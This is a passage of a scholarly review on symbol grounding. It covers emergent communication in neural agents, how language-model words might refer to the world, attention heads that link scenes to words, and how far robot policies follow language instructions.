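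It also exposes a limit of the forager simulations. Zubek, Korbak and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, argue that such models hold the field back by treating meaning as a mapping from signals to objects and signals as ready-made tokens. Cangelosi's foragers receive words through inputs that carry nothing else, so they never have to learn to distinguish a word such as "hello" from the smile that comes with it.

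### Evidence that would favor each direction

The two accounts partly agree. Harnad also wants words to relate to one another, and Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues insist that words always remain grounded in interaction. They disagree about what a learner starts with. For Harnad it is a set of names for categories, while for Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues it is a set of familiar routines that include words.

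Children's earliest words could help decide between these accounts. If Harnad is right, a child who has learned "ball" should soon respond to the word wherever there is a ball. If words begin as parts of routines, the child should at first respond to "ball" in the game where she learned it but not when the ball is lying among other toys. If children talk about absent things in single words before they show any grasp of how words combine, relations between words are unlikely to be what frees a word from its situation. Experimenters would have to test comprehension as well as speech, since a child may understand combinations before producing any.

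Existing work with machines does not settle which account is true of children. The zebra networks show that a learner can start with names and build on them, but not that children do so. DeeChee started more as the other account describes, storing each word with the whole situation in which it occurred. It never got further because nothing in its program related one word to another.

A fairer comparison would use two groups of identical robots that can learn how words combine. One group would learn its words from labeled objects and actions, and the other would hear the same words equally often during shared activities, such as building a tower. The experimenter would then test both groups on new word combinations and on requests for things out of sight. Better results from the second group would suggest that shared activities help robots use words outside the situations in which they learned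 them. If the first group did as well or better, an engineer could start by teaching names, although children might still learn in another way.

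## Codes that agents invent for themselves

People would supply the words in both halves of that experiment. Cangelosi's foragers and Steels's color robots, by contrast, had no existing language to learn, and since the mid-2010s many researchers have put neural networks in the same position. In this research, called *emergent communication*, agents get a shared task and a way to send each other tokens, but nobody tells them what the tokens mean. If the resulting code has structure, the agents cannot have copied that structure from a human language.

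### The signaling game

Most of this work builds on a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it.

Suppose the sender sees either a ball or a cup and can send 0 or 1, and the receiver then reaches into one of two boxes. The players can use 0 for the ball and 1 for the cup, or the reverse. Both arrangements, which Lewis called *signaling systems*, work perfectly, and once the players have settled on one, neither player gains by changing it alone. The players can also get stuck without a useful code. If the sender always sends 0, the receiver may as well ignore it, and then the sender gains nothing by varying its signal.

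Neural agents look for a signaling system by trial and error. The sender's network gives each signal a probability, depending on the state, and the receiver's network gives each act a probability, depending on the signal. The program draws a signal and an act at random from these probabilities, gives both agents the same reward, and adjusts both networks. A choice becomes more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. If the sender happens to send 0 for the ball and the receiver picks the right box, both will be slightly more likely to do the same again. Which signaling system the agents end up with depends on early chance successes like this one.

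As Zubek and colleagues explain, the philosopher Brian Skyrms later gave such signals two meanings, one based on what the sender has probably perceived and one on what the receiver will probably do. In the example, 0 would mean both "there is a ball" and "reach for the ball". The signals of Cangelosi's first foragers were ambiguous in the same way, between "edible" and "approach".

### Two ways to measure a code

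To find out what a code conveys, researchers often calculate the *mutual information* between messages and states. It measures, in bits, how much a message reduces uncertainty about the state:

*I*(*M*; *S*) = sum over all *m* and *s* of *p*(*m*, *s*) × log₂ [*p*(*m*, *s*) / (*p*(*m*) × *p*(*s*))]

Here *p*(*m*, *s*) is the probability that message *m* and state *s* occur together. Take two codes for four equally likely objects:

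| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | ka | ka |
| Red cup | ko | mo |
| Blue ball | ma | ma |
| Blue cup | mo | ko |

In both codes, each message occurs with exactly one object, so each of the four terms is 1/4 × log₂ [(1/4) / (1/16)], or half a bit. The total is 2 bits, which is enough to tell four objects apart. A code with one word for red things and another for blue things would give 1 bit.

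Mutual information cannot distinguish code 1, where "k" always means red and "a" always means ball, from code 2, where "a" still means ball but the first letter has no consistent meaning. *Topographic similarity* is meant to detect this difference. It compares the distance between two objects, here the number of attributes that differ, with the distance between their messages, here the number of letters one would have to change.

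| Pair | Between objects | Between messages, code 1 | Between messages, code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball, red cup | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red ball, blue ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red ball, blue cup | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cup, blue ball | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cup, blue cup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue ball, blue cup | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between the object and message columns. It is 1 for code 1 and −0.5 for code 2.

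A learner who has heard the first three words of code 1 can work out the fourth from the meanings of its letters, which isn't possible in code 2. In a 2003 simulation that Zubek and colleagues review, Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby and Henry Brighton passed a code down through generations of agents, with each generation encountering only some of the previous one's messages. Codes with reusable parts emerged, presumably because learners could reconstruct them from a sample.

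*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) applied topographic similarity to neural agents, and the measure has become widely used, according to the survey *Emergent Language* (2024). Its value is disputed. *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) cites a correlation of 0.83 between topographic similarity and how well agents handle new inputs, but *Emergent Communication* (2022) found no such connection when agents communicated about photographs. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) adds that the measure does not identify which token stands for which concept, so it cannot directly assess compositionality.

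A code can have high topographic similarity without having parts. The height of the column in a thermometer has a topographic similarity of 1 with temperature, because similar temperatures produce similar heights. The measure therefore detects an orderly relation between messages and meanings, whether it comes from combining words or from a simple scale.

### Agents that cannot understand themselves

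The sender in the signaling game only sends signals. In the Foraging Games of *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), two agents must also move around a 5 by 5 grid. Each perceives only the 3 by 3 cells around it, and neither can see the other. The grid contains two items with different scores, and each agent can read only one of the scores. To succeed, both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time, within ten steps. At each step, an agent sends one of four tokens, the numbers 0 to 3, which its partner receives one step later. The agents learn separately and share only the reward.

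Two agents that had trained together succeeded in nearly every test, including with scores they had not met in training. The researchers then paired each agent with an exact copy of itself:

| Training | Success with a partner | Success with a copy of itself | Similarity of the agents' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, only with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, also with their own copies | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
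| Three agents, only with one another | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

The agents in the first pair fail to communicate with copies of themselves because they have developed two codes. Agent A sends in one code, which B has learned to interpret, and B replies in another, which A has learned to interpret. Nothing in the training rewards them for making the two codes alike, so A has never had to interpret messages like its own. Adding a third agent that has to interpret both A and B favors similar messages from the two of them. Since A also has to interpret B, it then learns to interpret messages much like its own.

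A code can therefore work perfectly between two agents even when neither could understand its own messages. An observer could write a dictionary for A's tokens, but it would describe the pair's convention, not words that A has in the way an English speaker has "ball". A has one habit for sending and an unrelated habit for receiving, much like the chimpanzee Lana, who could ask for a banana but not hand one over on request. High success in a communication game is no evidence that an agent's tokens would pass a reversal test. The success of the group of three is more interesting because nobody trained those agents to understand themselves. They gained the ability from having to share a convention with more than one partner.

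A second game tests whether messages can be about the past. The agents stand still for six steps while two items appear at different times, each in view of at least one agent. They must then collect the items in the order they appeared, and can exchange tokens only when in neighboring cells. Agents from groups of three succeeded 97.5 percent of the time. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the agents' strings of tokens to predict where and when an item had appeared, and it did better than chance on both.

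The tokens evidently carry information about earlier events at other places, so the speaker's use of them shows displacement. The classifier does not show which parts of this information the partner uses, but the pair could hardly succeed so often if the partner used none of it. This kind of displacement requires only a memory, which each network has, and does not require relations between tokens.

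Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also call the code compositional, because topographic similarity was higher in larger groups. They measured it against item scores and positions, which are both scales, so the thermometer problem applies. With only four tokens, an agent needs strings of tokens to convey a score and a position, but the measure does not show that any token has the same meaning in different strings.

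### Messages about the sender

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, designed a game in which the agents need to communicate only about themselves. Each of two agents has a private state, 0, 1 or 2, which it perceives only at the first of ten steps and must then remember. At every step it sends one of seven tokens, one of which means silence, and makes two choices, one based on its own state and one on its partner's. The right choice about the partner is:

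choice = remainder of (partner's state + own context + step number) ÷ 3

The context is a number from 0 to 5 that the agent can perceive. If the partner's state is 2, the context is 4 and the step number is 3, the sum is 9 and the right choice is 0. At the next step the right choice is 1, so an agent cannot succeed by repeating one choice.

Wu and Xiao call a token *indexical* with respect to its sender if it meets three criteria:

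1. The token carries much more information about the sender's state than about anyone else's: *I*(token; own state) ≫ *I*(token; other's state).
2. Once the sender's state is known, the sender's context adds almost no information about the token: *I*(token; context | own state) ≈ 0.
3. The agents do much worse without messages.

The first criterion establishes what the token is about, the second that the sender uses the same rule in every context, and the third that the message is useful to the receiver. The agents' tokens met all three in ten training runs. Agents made the right choice about their partner 91 percent of the time with messages and 33 percent of the time, which is chance level, without them.

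The criteria are modeled on Kaplan's account of words such as "I". They require a stable rule, which takes the place of Kaplan's "character", and a referent that depends on the sender. Wu and Xiao call this a structural likeness, not an equivalence. The likeness is limited because all English speakers follow the same rule for "I", whereas each of these agents has its own code. Messages improved the average score by 29 percentage points between trained partners, but by only about 4 when Wu and Xiao paired A with A or B with B. The tokens also don't need to express "I". A token can convey just "state 2" because each agent receives its partner's messages through a separate input, which indicates whose state it is.

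A low-battery light would meet the same criteria. It depends on its own device's battery, works the same way in every room, and gives the user information not otherwise available. So the criteria identify tokens that are indices in Peirce's sense and have the sender as their object, rather than indexical expressions.

Wu and Xiao expected this result, because the partner needs to know the sender's state. They were more interested in whether agents would monitor their own messages. They gave each agent an echo of the token it had just sent, replaced the echo with a random token a quarter of the time, and penalized agents slightly for speaking. After a false echo, agents were on average 12 percentage points more likely to speak again, though the increase was tiny in some runs. An agent could compare the echo with the token it had chosen, which stayed in its memory even when noise had replaced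 the token on the way. Agents trained without an echo communicated almost as well but did not react this way.

An obvious objection is that the agents had merely learned to use an input that the researchers built for them. Four control tests address it, mostly by forcing an echo to be wrong:

1. Some agents received an echo from a different episode, with the same overall mix of tokens. They learned to communicate, but a false echo had practically no effect on them, whereas it made agents with a true echo 23 percentage points more likely to speak.
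2. Other agents received both agents' tokens in random order, without labels. A change to their own token made them 24 points more likely to speak, and a change to their partner's token only 7 points, so they had learned which token was theirs.
3. Wu and Xiao replaced the message that followed a false echo with one from another episode. The original message improved the partner's accuracy by 8 points more than the replacement did. Agents also reacted less at later steps, when a correction was worth less.
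4. In a version where an agent's state could change partway through, the change itself prompted the agent to speak. After a false echo, the agent sent the token for its new state instead of repeating the old token or copying the echo.

These tests are good evidence that the agents learned the comparison and did not just react to an extra input. Unlike a thermostat, which compares a reading with a target set by people, the agent compares the token it gets back with one determined by its own learned code. The check shows only whether the right token went out, not whether the partner understood it. An agent could even check its messages perfectly without being able to interpret them as a receiver would.

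Wu and Xiao study only structures that some theories of consciousness treat as necessary, such as a representation of a state as one's own. Despite their paper's title, they suspend judgment on whether their agents feel anything, and they state that the agents do not meet the full requirements of any such theory. A language model may say "I" only because people do, so they use agents that invent their own codes and have no human text to learn from. This rules out copying people as an explanation for the agents' messages about themselves, but the reward provides another explanation, because an agent that gains by reporting its state will learn to report it whether or not it has any experience.

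### A dance that changes its reference point

Honeybees use the *waggle dance* to tell one another where food is. Species that dance on horizontal combs point straight at the food. On a vertical comb a bee cannot do this, so it uses "up" to represent the direction of the sun. If the food is 40 degrees to the right of the sun, the bee dances 40 degrees to the right of vertical. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (Chrupała, 2026) simulates how a population could get from the first code to the second without a period of misunderstanding between dancers and followers.

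The simulation has 60 colonies of 80 bee-like workers. Colonies that forage well have more descendants, which inherit traits such as how precisely workers dance and how often they follow a dance. On horizontal combs, pointing evolved when food was moderately hard to find. When food was very scarce, too few workers found any to dance about, and when it was abundant, workers found it without help.

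Chrupała then gave colonies an advantage for building steeper combs. For food in the direction that the comb faces, the strength of each code depends on the tilt of the comb:

pointing = cos(tilt)

gravity = sin(tilt)

At a tilt of 30 degrees, pointing has a strength of 0.87 and gravity 0.5. At 60 degrees the values are reversed. Each colony has two inherited weights, one for how much its dancers rely on gravity and one for how much its followers do. Both weights start at zero and can change in small steps, so a colony can use a mixture of the codes. But if the two weights diverge, followers fly in the wrong direction.

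In the most favorable conditions Chrupała found, 95 of 100 runs ended with mostly vertical combs and a gravity code that dancers and followers shared, and foraging never collapsed. The switch was most reliable when vertical combs brought a large benefit and mutations were large, a combination that Chrupała does not consider especially plausible for real bees. The result shows only that such a change is possible. Chrupała programmed both codes, so the agents invented neither, and evolution determined how much the colonies used each.

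The pointing dance is an icon, because its direction matches the direction of the food. The gravity dance is more abstract, since nothing about "up" resembles the sun. But it is not arbitrary in the way the word "ball" is, because a small change in the direction of the food still produces a small change in the dance. Both dances refer to food that is out of sight, so they are another case of displacement without a system of related signs.

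### Ready-made tokens and ready-made channels

Zubek and colleagues make three general criticisms of simulations like these. First, communication rarely emerges in them, because the researchers supply the tokens and a separate channel to carry them. The tokens are also *amodal*, meaning they have no physical properties, such as loudness or direction, that could affect what they mean. Second, communication usually has only one function, which the researchers reward directly. Third, the models treat meaning as a mapping from signals to things.

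Zubek and colleagues trace the third habit partly to Skyrms's reinterpretation of Lewis. They counted 138 uses of "coordination" in Lewis's book and 7 in Skyrms's, but 11 uses of "information" in Lewis's and 358 in Skyrms's. The mapping can also be less meaningful than it seems. In a 2018 study they cite, agents that named pictures for each other still succeeded when the pictures were random noise, so their code must have relied on low-level differences between images rather than on what the images showed.

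In a 2016 simulation by Paul Grouchy and colleagues, robots that could not see each other produced offspring whenever two of them met. Each robot emitted a continuous signal. In most populations, the signal came to reflect the robot's position, and in some, it later came to depend on the partner's signal as well. This exchange steered the two robots toward each other, and no single signal had a fixed referent.

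The criticisms apply to the newer studies to different degrees. The Foraging Games and Wu and Xiao's game both use numbers sent through a dedicated channel, although in one of Wu and Xiao's control tests the agents had to discover which of two unlabeled tokens was their own. The Foraging Games answer the criticism about function better, because the agents are rewarded for collecting items, not for describing them. The physical form of Chrupała's dances matters, because the tilt of the comb determines what a dance can convey. However, without the idea of mapping it would be hard to say what is wrong with the pair that fails with its own copies, since the failure is easiest to describe as two mappings that do not match.

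In 2009, Hutchins and Johnson similarly concluded that the models show how structure emerges among symbols but not how anything becomes a symbol. They asked which of Peirce's three types of sign the models had produced. They define a symbol as any sign that refers by convention, so the arbitrary tokens in these simulations qualify. But the tokens are symbols from the start, because a token that arrives through a dedicated channel can only be a signal. An animal has no such channel and has to work out which of the things it sees, hears and feels are signals.

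One proposal takes bonobo gestures as a more realistic starting point. An infant that wants its mother to carry it may move away from her, lean back with its arms out, and hold still. The pose is part of what the infant does when its mother picks it up, so it is an icon of being carried. It is already partly detached from the action, because it comes beforehand and the mother sees it instead of feeling it. Researchers could build a model that starts from actions like these and test whether they turn into arbitrary signs. There is a hint of this in a version of the Foraging Games without messages. Agents succeeded in 60 percent of a set of difficult episodes when they could see each other and 40 percent when they could not, so they were learning something from their partner's movements.

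### Which codes are more than indexical

Hutchins and Johnson call the tokens symbols because they are arbitrary and conventional. Deacon would call most of the same tokens indices, because each agent relies only on a learned correlation between a token and a state. Deacon's standard is more useful for comparing these codes, since nearly all of them are arbitrary.

By that standard, Wu and Xiao's tokens are indexical. Each token indicates one of three states, and no token affects what another means. The self-monitoring does not change this, because it checks whether a token was sent correctly, not how tokens relate to one another. Chrupała's dances are icons that also work as indices, because finding food causes a worker to dance.

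The two-agent code in the Foraging Games is also indexical, and it fails the reversal test. The codes that also work between an agent and its copy pass a version of that test, and the messages about past events pass a test of displacement, but a code could pass both without relations between its tokens. The extension test would be more informative. The researchers could leave certain combinations of score and position out of training, then check whether an agent produces a suitable string for a new combination and whether its partner responds correctly. The published tests used new scores from within the range of the old ones, which a code based on a scale could handle.

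Two older experiments in Zubek and colleagues' review produced codes that are more plausibly partly symbolic. In one, published by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel in 2018, simulated agents had to tell one another what to do and which landmark to do it to. The researchers penalized large vocabularies, and the agents developed one token for an action such as "go to" and another for the landmark. Because the same action can be paired with different landmarks, each token adds information, unlike the verbs of Cangelosi's foragers.

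In 2012, Ruth Schulz and colleagues reported on mobile robots that explored an office and invented names for places where they met. The robots then developed words for distances and directions between named places, and used these words to name places that neither robot had visited. When a robot later reached such a place, it could connect the name with what it found there. The name first got its meaning from its relations to other words, as "zebra" did for Cangelosi's networks. The robots invented the words, but the researchers designed the games that determined how to combine them.

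## Language models: words related to words before they are tied to the world

Schulz's robots started from places they had visited and only then relied on relations between words. A language model starts from those relations, as in the last of Cangelosi's three diagrams, where lines connect only words. Engineers may or may not later connect the model to a camera or a robot arm. Researchers have yet to show whether anything ties its words to objects, and whether such a tie affects what the model does.

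### How much of the world's structure text contains

Relations between words partly mirror relations between things. People write about cats and dogs in similar sentences, so a model that learns only from text gives the two words similar vectors. A vision model that learns only from images gives photographs of cats and dogs similar vectors because the animals look alike. If the two sets of similarities match well enough, someone could work out which word goes with which pictures without seeing any word paired with a picture.

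Suppose the text model has the words "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the vision model has three unlabeled groups of photographs, A, B and C:

| Words | Similarity | Photographs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.8 | A, B | 0.7 |
| dog, truck | 0.3 | A, C | 0.3 |
| cat, truck | 0.1 | B, C | 0.1 |

A and B must be "dog" and "cat", the two most similar words, so C is "truck". "Dog" is closer to "truck" than "cat" is, and A is closer to C than B is, so A is "dog" and B is "cat".

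In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review experiments of this kind. In one by Schnaus and colleagues, a computer tried every way of assigning ten words to ten groups of images, and the best-fitting assignment was up to 100 percent correct. A faster method, which does not try every assignment, led to a classifier that had been given no labeled images. It correctly named 51 percent of the images in a standard ten-category test, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

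A few known pairs make the task easier. Aho and colleagues gave a program some words with matching images, then two new words and two new images. The program chose the pairing that best preserved the similarities to the known pairs. It was right about 80 percent of the time with 21 known pairs and 90 percent with 83, compared with 50 percent for guessing. As with the grounding sets in dictionaries, a small number of direct links can be enough to work out many others.

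Text also preserves some of the structure of color. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which the language model GPT-3 received a few color words, with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light in each, and then produced good codes for other color words. But text leaves gaps. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a language model with a person born blind, who learns from language what animals look like. Such a person agrees with sighted people on most points, but not on the animals' colors.

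The numbers in the table fit cats, dogs and trucks, but they would fit three towns equally well if two of the towns were close together. The numbers alone therefore don't make "cat" refer to cats. For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that structural similarity can contribute to reference but cannot establish it alone.

Some researchers attribute the match between text and images to models converging on a fundamental level of reality, an idea called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp reject this conclusion. The common structure could also come from the methods that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people wrote all the texts and took all the photographs. The last possibility would still matter for grounding, because people's shared surroundings would have left traces in what they write.

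### Whether a text-trained model's words refer

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the dictionary argument a new form in 2020. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing except to the castaways. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, so the prediction of failure no longer holds, but the thought experiment still leaves open whether good answers are about anything.

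One reply is that they are, but only thanks to people. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that language models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world:

human route: question → human-written content → propositions

model route: question → prompt → trained model → output → propositions

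A *proposition* here is the set of possible situations in which a claim is true. For a question *h*, the model's answer is sound if every proposition that a user takes from it is one that a well-informed person could have taken from reliable human sources:

*P*(model, *h*) ⊆ *P*(human, *h*)

Floridi and colleagues call anything outside that set a hallucination. A hallucination can therefore happen to be true, and an answer within the set can be false if the human sources are wrong. People also have a third route, experience, which leads directly from their situation to the world. Someone who wonders what color snow is can go outside and look. The model has no such route, so it depends on content that people have already grounded. Harnad reaches a similar conclusion about ChatGPT in *Language writ large*.

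The diagram makes the dependence clear, but it cannot show that the output has no meaning of its own. Its last arrow, from output to propositions, is defined as the user's interpretation, so the user supplies the meaning in every case. Someone who thinks the output already refers to snow would draw that arrow differently. The lack of a route through experience is a stronger point, but it applies only to models without sensors.

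Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model trained on text can do better than borrow. They set two conditions for an internal state to represent something:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through a chain of causes that may be long and indirect.
2. Evolution, learning or training preserved the state because carrying this information helped the system succeed.

Smoke meets the first condition with respect to fire but not the second, so it cannot misrepresent fire. A representation can be wrong because it has a function that it can fail to perform.

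For the first condition, they point out that few people have come near enriched uranium. Most people's thoughts are about uranium because they learned the word from others, who may have learned it the same way. This chain leads back to someone who handled uranium, and a language model adds another link.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model that only predicts text succeeds when it gets the next piece of text right, whether or not that text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage of training, in which people rank the model's answers, partly by whether they are true. A second program learns to predict the rankings, and the model is adjusted to score well with that program. The success of an answer about the boiling point of water then depends on the temperature at which water boils. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in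 narrow domains. Networks trained on lists of moves in a board game develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, and changing those states changes the moves they predict.

One weakness in this argument is that the people who rank answers reward what they believe, so training favors a false answer when they share a false belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation need not be accurate, since prey animals often react to predators that are not there. But this explains only how a state whose function is to track the truth can fail to do so. If raters' approval regularly failed to match the truth, approval would explain why the state survived training, and it would be more natural to say that the state's function was to win approval. When a program checks the answers, for example by running code that the model wrote, an answer's success does not depend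 on a rater's opinion.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of their argument, objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behavior. If that is enough for representation, many devices have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they don't claim that meeting their conditions gives something understanding or a mind. They also concede that a model's states may divide the world in ways foreign to people, so the state behind "ball" might represent something that doesn't exactly match balls. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them that only a link to the world itself can solve the grounding problem, but holds that it remains unsolved.

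On another view, a language model's words would refer without any particular kind of training, because they come from a speech community whose words refer. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen reach this view by applying two earlier arguments, summarized by Xie and Alanwar, to language models. Saul Kripke argued that someone attaches a name to a thing once and a chain of speakers then passes it on. Hilary Putnam added that a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" correctly, because the community has experts who can.

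It is hard to say what makes something a member of the community. A sticker printed with "ball" also carries an English word with an English history. The word refers to balls, but the sticker does not refer to anything. A person who confuses elms with beeches, unlike the sticker, accepts correction from someone who knows trees. A language model can also change how it uses a word when a user corrects it, at least for the rest of the conversation, so it is closer to this person than the sticker is. Whether this is enough to make it a member depends on whether membership requires an intention to use words as others do.

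The positions differ on what would happen if all people vanished while a model kept producing text. For Floridi and colleagues, nobody would be left to turn the output into claims. On the other two views, "uranium" would still refer to uranium, because reference depends on how the model came to use the word. On these views, a word can therefore be grounded in the sense that its connection to the world needs no outside interpreter, even though people had to create that connection.

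### Embeddings as indices

Levin (2026), in *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science*, argues that *embeddings*, the vectors that represent words in a language model, are indices in Peirce's sense. The argument builds on Weatherby and Justie's 2022 description of neural networks as "indexical AI". In older AI programs, a programmer decided what each token stood for. In a language model, training sets the position of the vector for "king" in response to millions of sentences that also contain words such as "queen" and "throne". Levin concludes that this position is caused rather than conventional.

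Peirce required an index to refer to its object "by virtue of being really affected by that Object". Wind physically turns a weathervane, but a king has no such effect on the vector for the word "king". Levin anticipates this objection and answers that the cause need not be physical contact. In Levin's view, a statistical process is enough if it is real and determines the sign's position.

The process is real, but it links the vector directly to sentences and only indirectly to kings. If writers began to use "king" differently, a newly trained model would put the word somewhere else, even if kings had stayed the same. The vector would stay where it was if kings changed and nobody wrote about it. It is thus an index of how people use the word, and can indicate something about kings only as far as kings have influenced what people write.

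Training produces the vectors for "unicorn" and "horse" in the same way and gives them equally definite positions. But no unicorn ever affected the vector for "unicorn", so by Peirce's standard it cannot be an index of unicorns. Training alone therefore does not provide the real connection that an index needs. For "horse", that connection runs through the people who saw horses and wrote about them, a chain that Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on.

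Levin also draws too sharp a contrast with convention. "King" occurs near "throne" because English speakers, by convention, use these sounds and letters for related things. Training captures that convention without anyone having to state it.

Deacon would describe the same vectors differently. They record which words occur with which others, so a model trained only on text has the upper layer of his hierarchy, the relations between words, without the lower layer, the links between words and objects. On his account, the model's words are therefore not indices of objects.

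### How a scene comes to influence a word

A model that receives scenes as well as speech could acquire the missing links. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to test whether such links form when a model is trained only to predict what comes next.

Wu and colleagues mainly use transcripts of conversations with children, in which the transcribers also noted what was happening, for example that a child takes a book from her mother. They gave every word two separate tokens, so "book" in a description of the scene and "book" in speech are different tokens. The model receives these as two unrelated numbers and has to learn any connection between them.

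To test for a connection, they described a scene in which a child asks for a new book and had the model continue the child's remark "I love this". They compared this with the same remark after a scene with a toy in place of the book. The measure is *surprisal*, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability:

surprisal = −log *P*(word | context)

gain = surprisal after the wrong scene − surprisal after the right scene

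If the model gives the spoken word "book" a probability of 0.20 after the book scene and 0.01 after the toy scene, the surprisals are 1.6 and 4.6 (with natural logarithms), and the gain is 3. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 nouns. They used ten contexts for each noun, and the other 99 nouns supplied the wrong scenes. None of these test contexts occurred in training.

The gain grew steadily in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design that keeps a running summary of the text. It barely appeared in LSTMs, an older design that also uses a running summary. Wu and colleagues think this is because LSTMs can't retrieve an earlier item by its content.

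They then looked for the components responsible in a transformer with 12 layers. In the middle layers they found attention heads that carry information from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word, and they called these *aggregate heads*. A head counted as one if at least 30 percent of its measured influence followed this path. *Gather heads*, in earlier layers, collect information from the preceding words at the scene token. Late in training, Wu and colleagues switched off each group and compared the effect with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers:

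| Heads switched off | Surprisal | Surprisal with random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | – |
| Gather heads | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |

The typical probability of the right word roughly halved without the aggregate heads, which numbered about seven on average. Removing the gather heads had no such effect, perhaps because the test sentences were so simple that the scene word alone was enough. The experiment shows that the aggregate heads help cause the model to predict the right word, which a correlation between heads and scenes would not show.

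In this first setup, the "scene" is a string of words that a transcriber chose, so the model has learned to connect one vocabulary with another. Wu and colleagues grant that their experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols connect with one another. They therefore repeated it with photographs and conversations about them. DINOv2, the image-only vision model that Vera also used, turned each photograph into vectors. To create the wrong scene, they used an image generator to paint over the object in question. The gain appeared again but was smaller. Switching off the strictest group of aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, compared with 7.87 for random heads. They also found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA, a full-sized vision-language model, but did not test them by switching them off.

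Wu and colleagues argue that the models learned more than which tokens occur together. For each noun, they counted the stretches of training text that contained both its scene token and its speech token. Early in training, these counts predicted fairly well which nouns had a large gain. Later they predicted the gain less well, although it kept rising. In LSTMs, the counts predicted the gain better as training went on, but the gain stayed small.

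This shows that the strength of a link is not simply proportional to how often the two tokens have occurred together, but the link could still be an association. A learner that has practiced every pair enough will do well on all of them, and the number of repetitions will then no longer explain the remaining differences. A stronger test would never put the scene token and the speech token for "horse" in the same stretch of text during training. If the scene token still made the speech token more likely, the model must have inferred the connection from relations with other words, as in the matching of words with unlabeled photographs.

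For now, the aggregate heads are best described as a mechanism for indexical use. A horse in the scene makes the model more likely to produce "horse", just as a ball makes the taught robot say "ball". Unlike the robot's word, the model's "horse" also depends on the sentence so far, so it is tied both to a scene and to other words, as in Cangelosi's second diagram. The tests measured only how a scene affects the choice of word, not whether the word would help the model pick out a scene.

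### Changing the instruction but not the scene

Robots that take instructions provide that reverse test. Engineers make a vision-language-action model by taking a network trained on text and captioned images and training it further on recordings of robots at work. Researchers call the finished model a *policy*. Many policies succeed on more than 95 percent of standard tasks, but this does not show that the words made any difference. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without instructions. Its success rate averaged 44.6 percent across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of policy with instructions.

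This can happen because a scene often reveals the task. *RoboFollow* (2026) measures how far it does so by the uncertainty about the task that remains once the policy has seen the scene:

scene entropy = −sum over tasks of *p*(task | scene) × log₂ *p*(task | scene)

The entropy of the task given the scene is zero if each scene always comes with the same task, so the instruction adds no information about what to do. If ten tasks are equally likely in one scene, the entropy is 3.3 bits, and the policy has to use the words to identify the task.

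Researchers can separate the two influences by keeping the scene the same and changing what the instruction asks for. Xie and Alanwar did this with two policies in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. In one part, where a single scene goes with ten goals, the policy OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97 percent of trials and did equally well with paraphrases. In another part, where each target object has its own arrangement of surrounding objects, the same kind of policy carried out the new instruction in at most 1 percent of trials and nearly always picked up the usual object. Training one policy on both parts made no difference.

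Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a similar test with four policies in simulation and two on real robots. Every object they asked for was visible and within reach. To compare such results, *MESA* (2026) defines a *language following rate*, the share of completed tasks that were the right ones:

rate = *S* ÷ (*S* + *D*)

Here *S* is how often the policy did what the instruction asked, and *D* is how often it completed another possible task. The last column of this table shows the formula's result for both studies, counting the scene's usual task as the only alternative.

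| Test | Policy | Did the instructed task | Did the usual task | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Alanwar, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT | 0–1% | 97–100% | 0–1% |
| | π0.5 | 28% | 30% | 48% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% | 14% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% | 1% |
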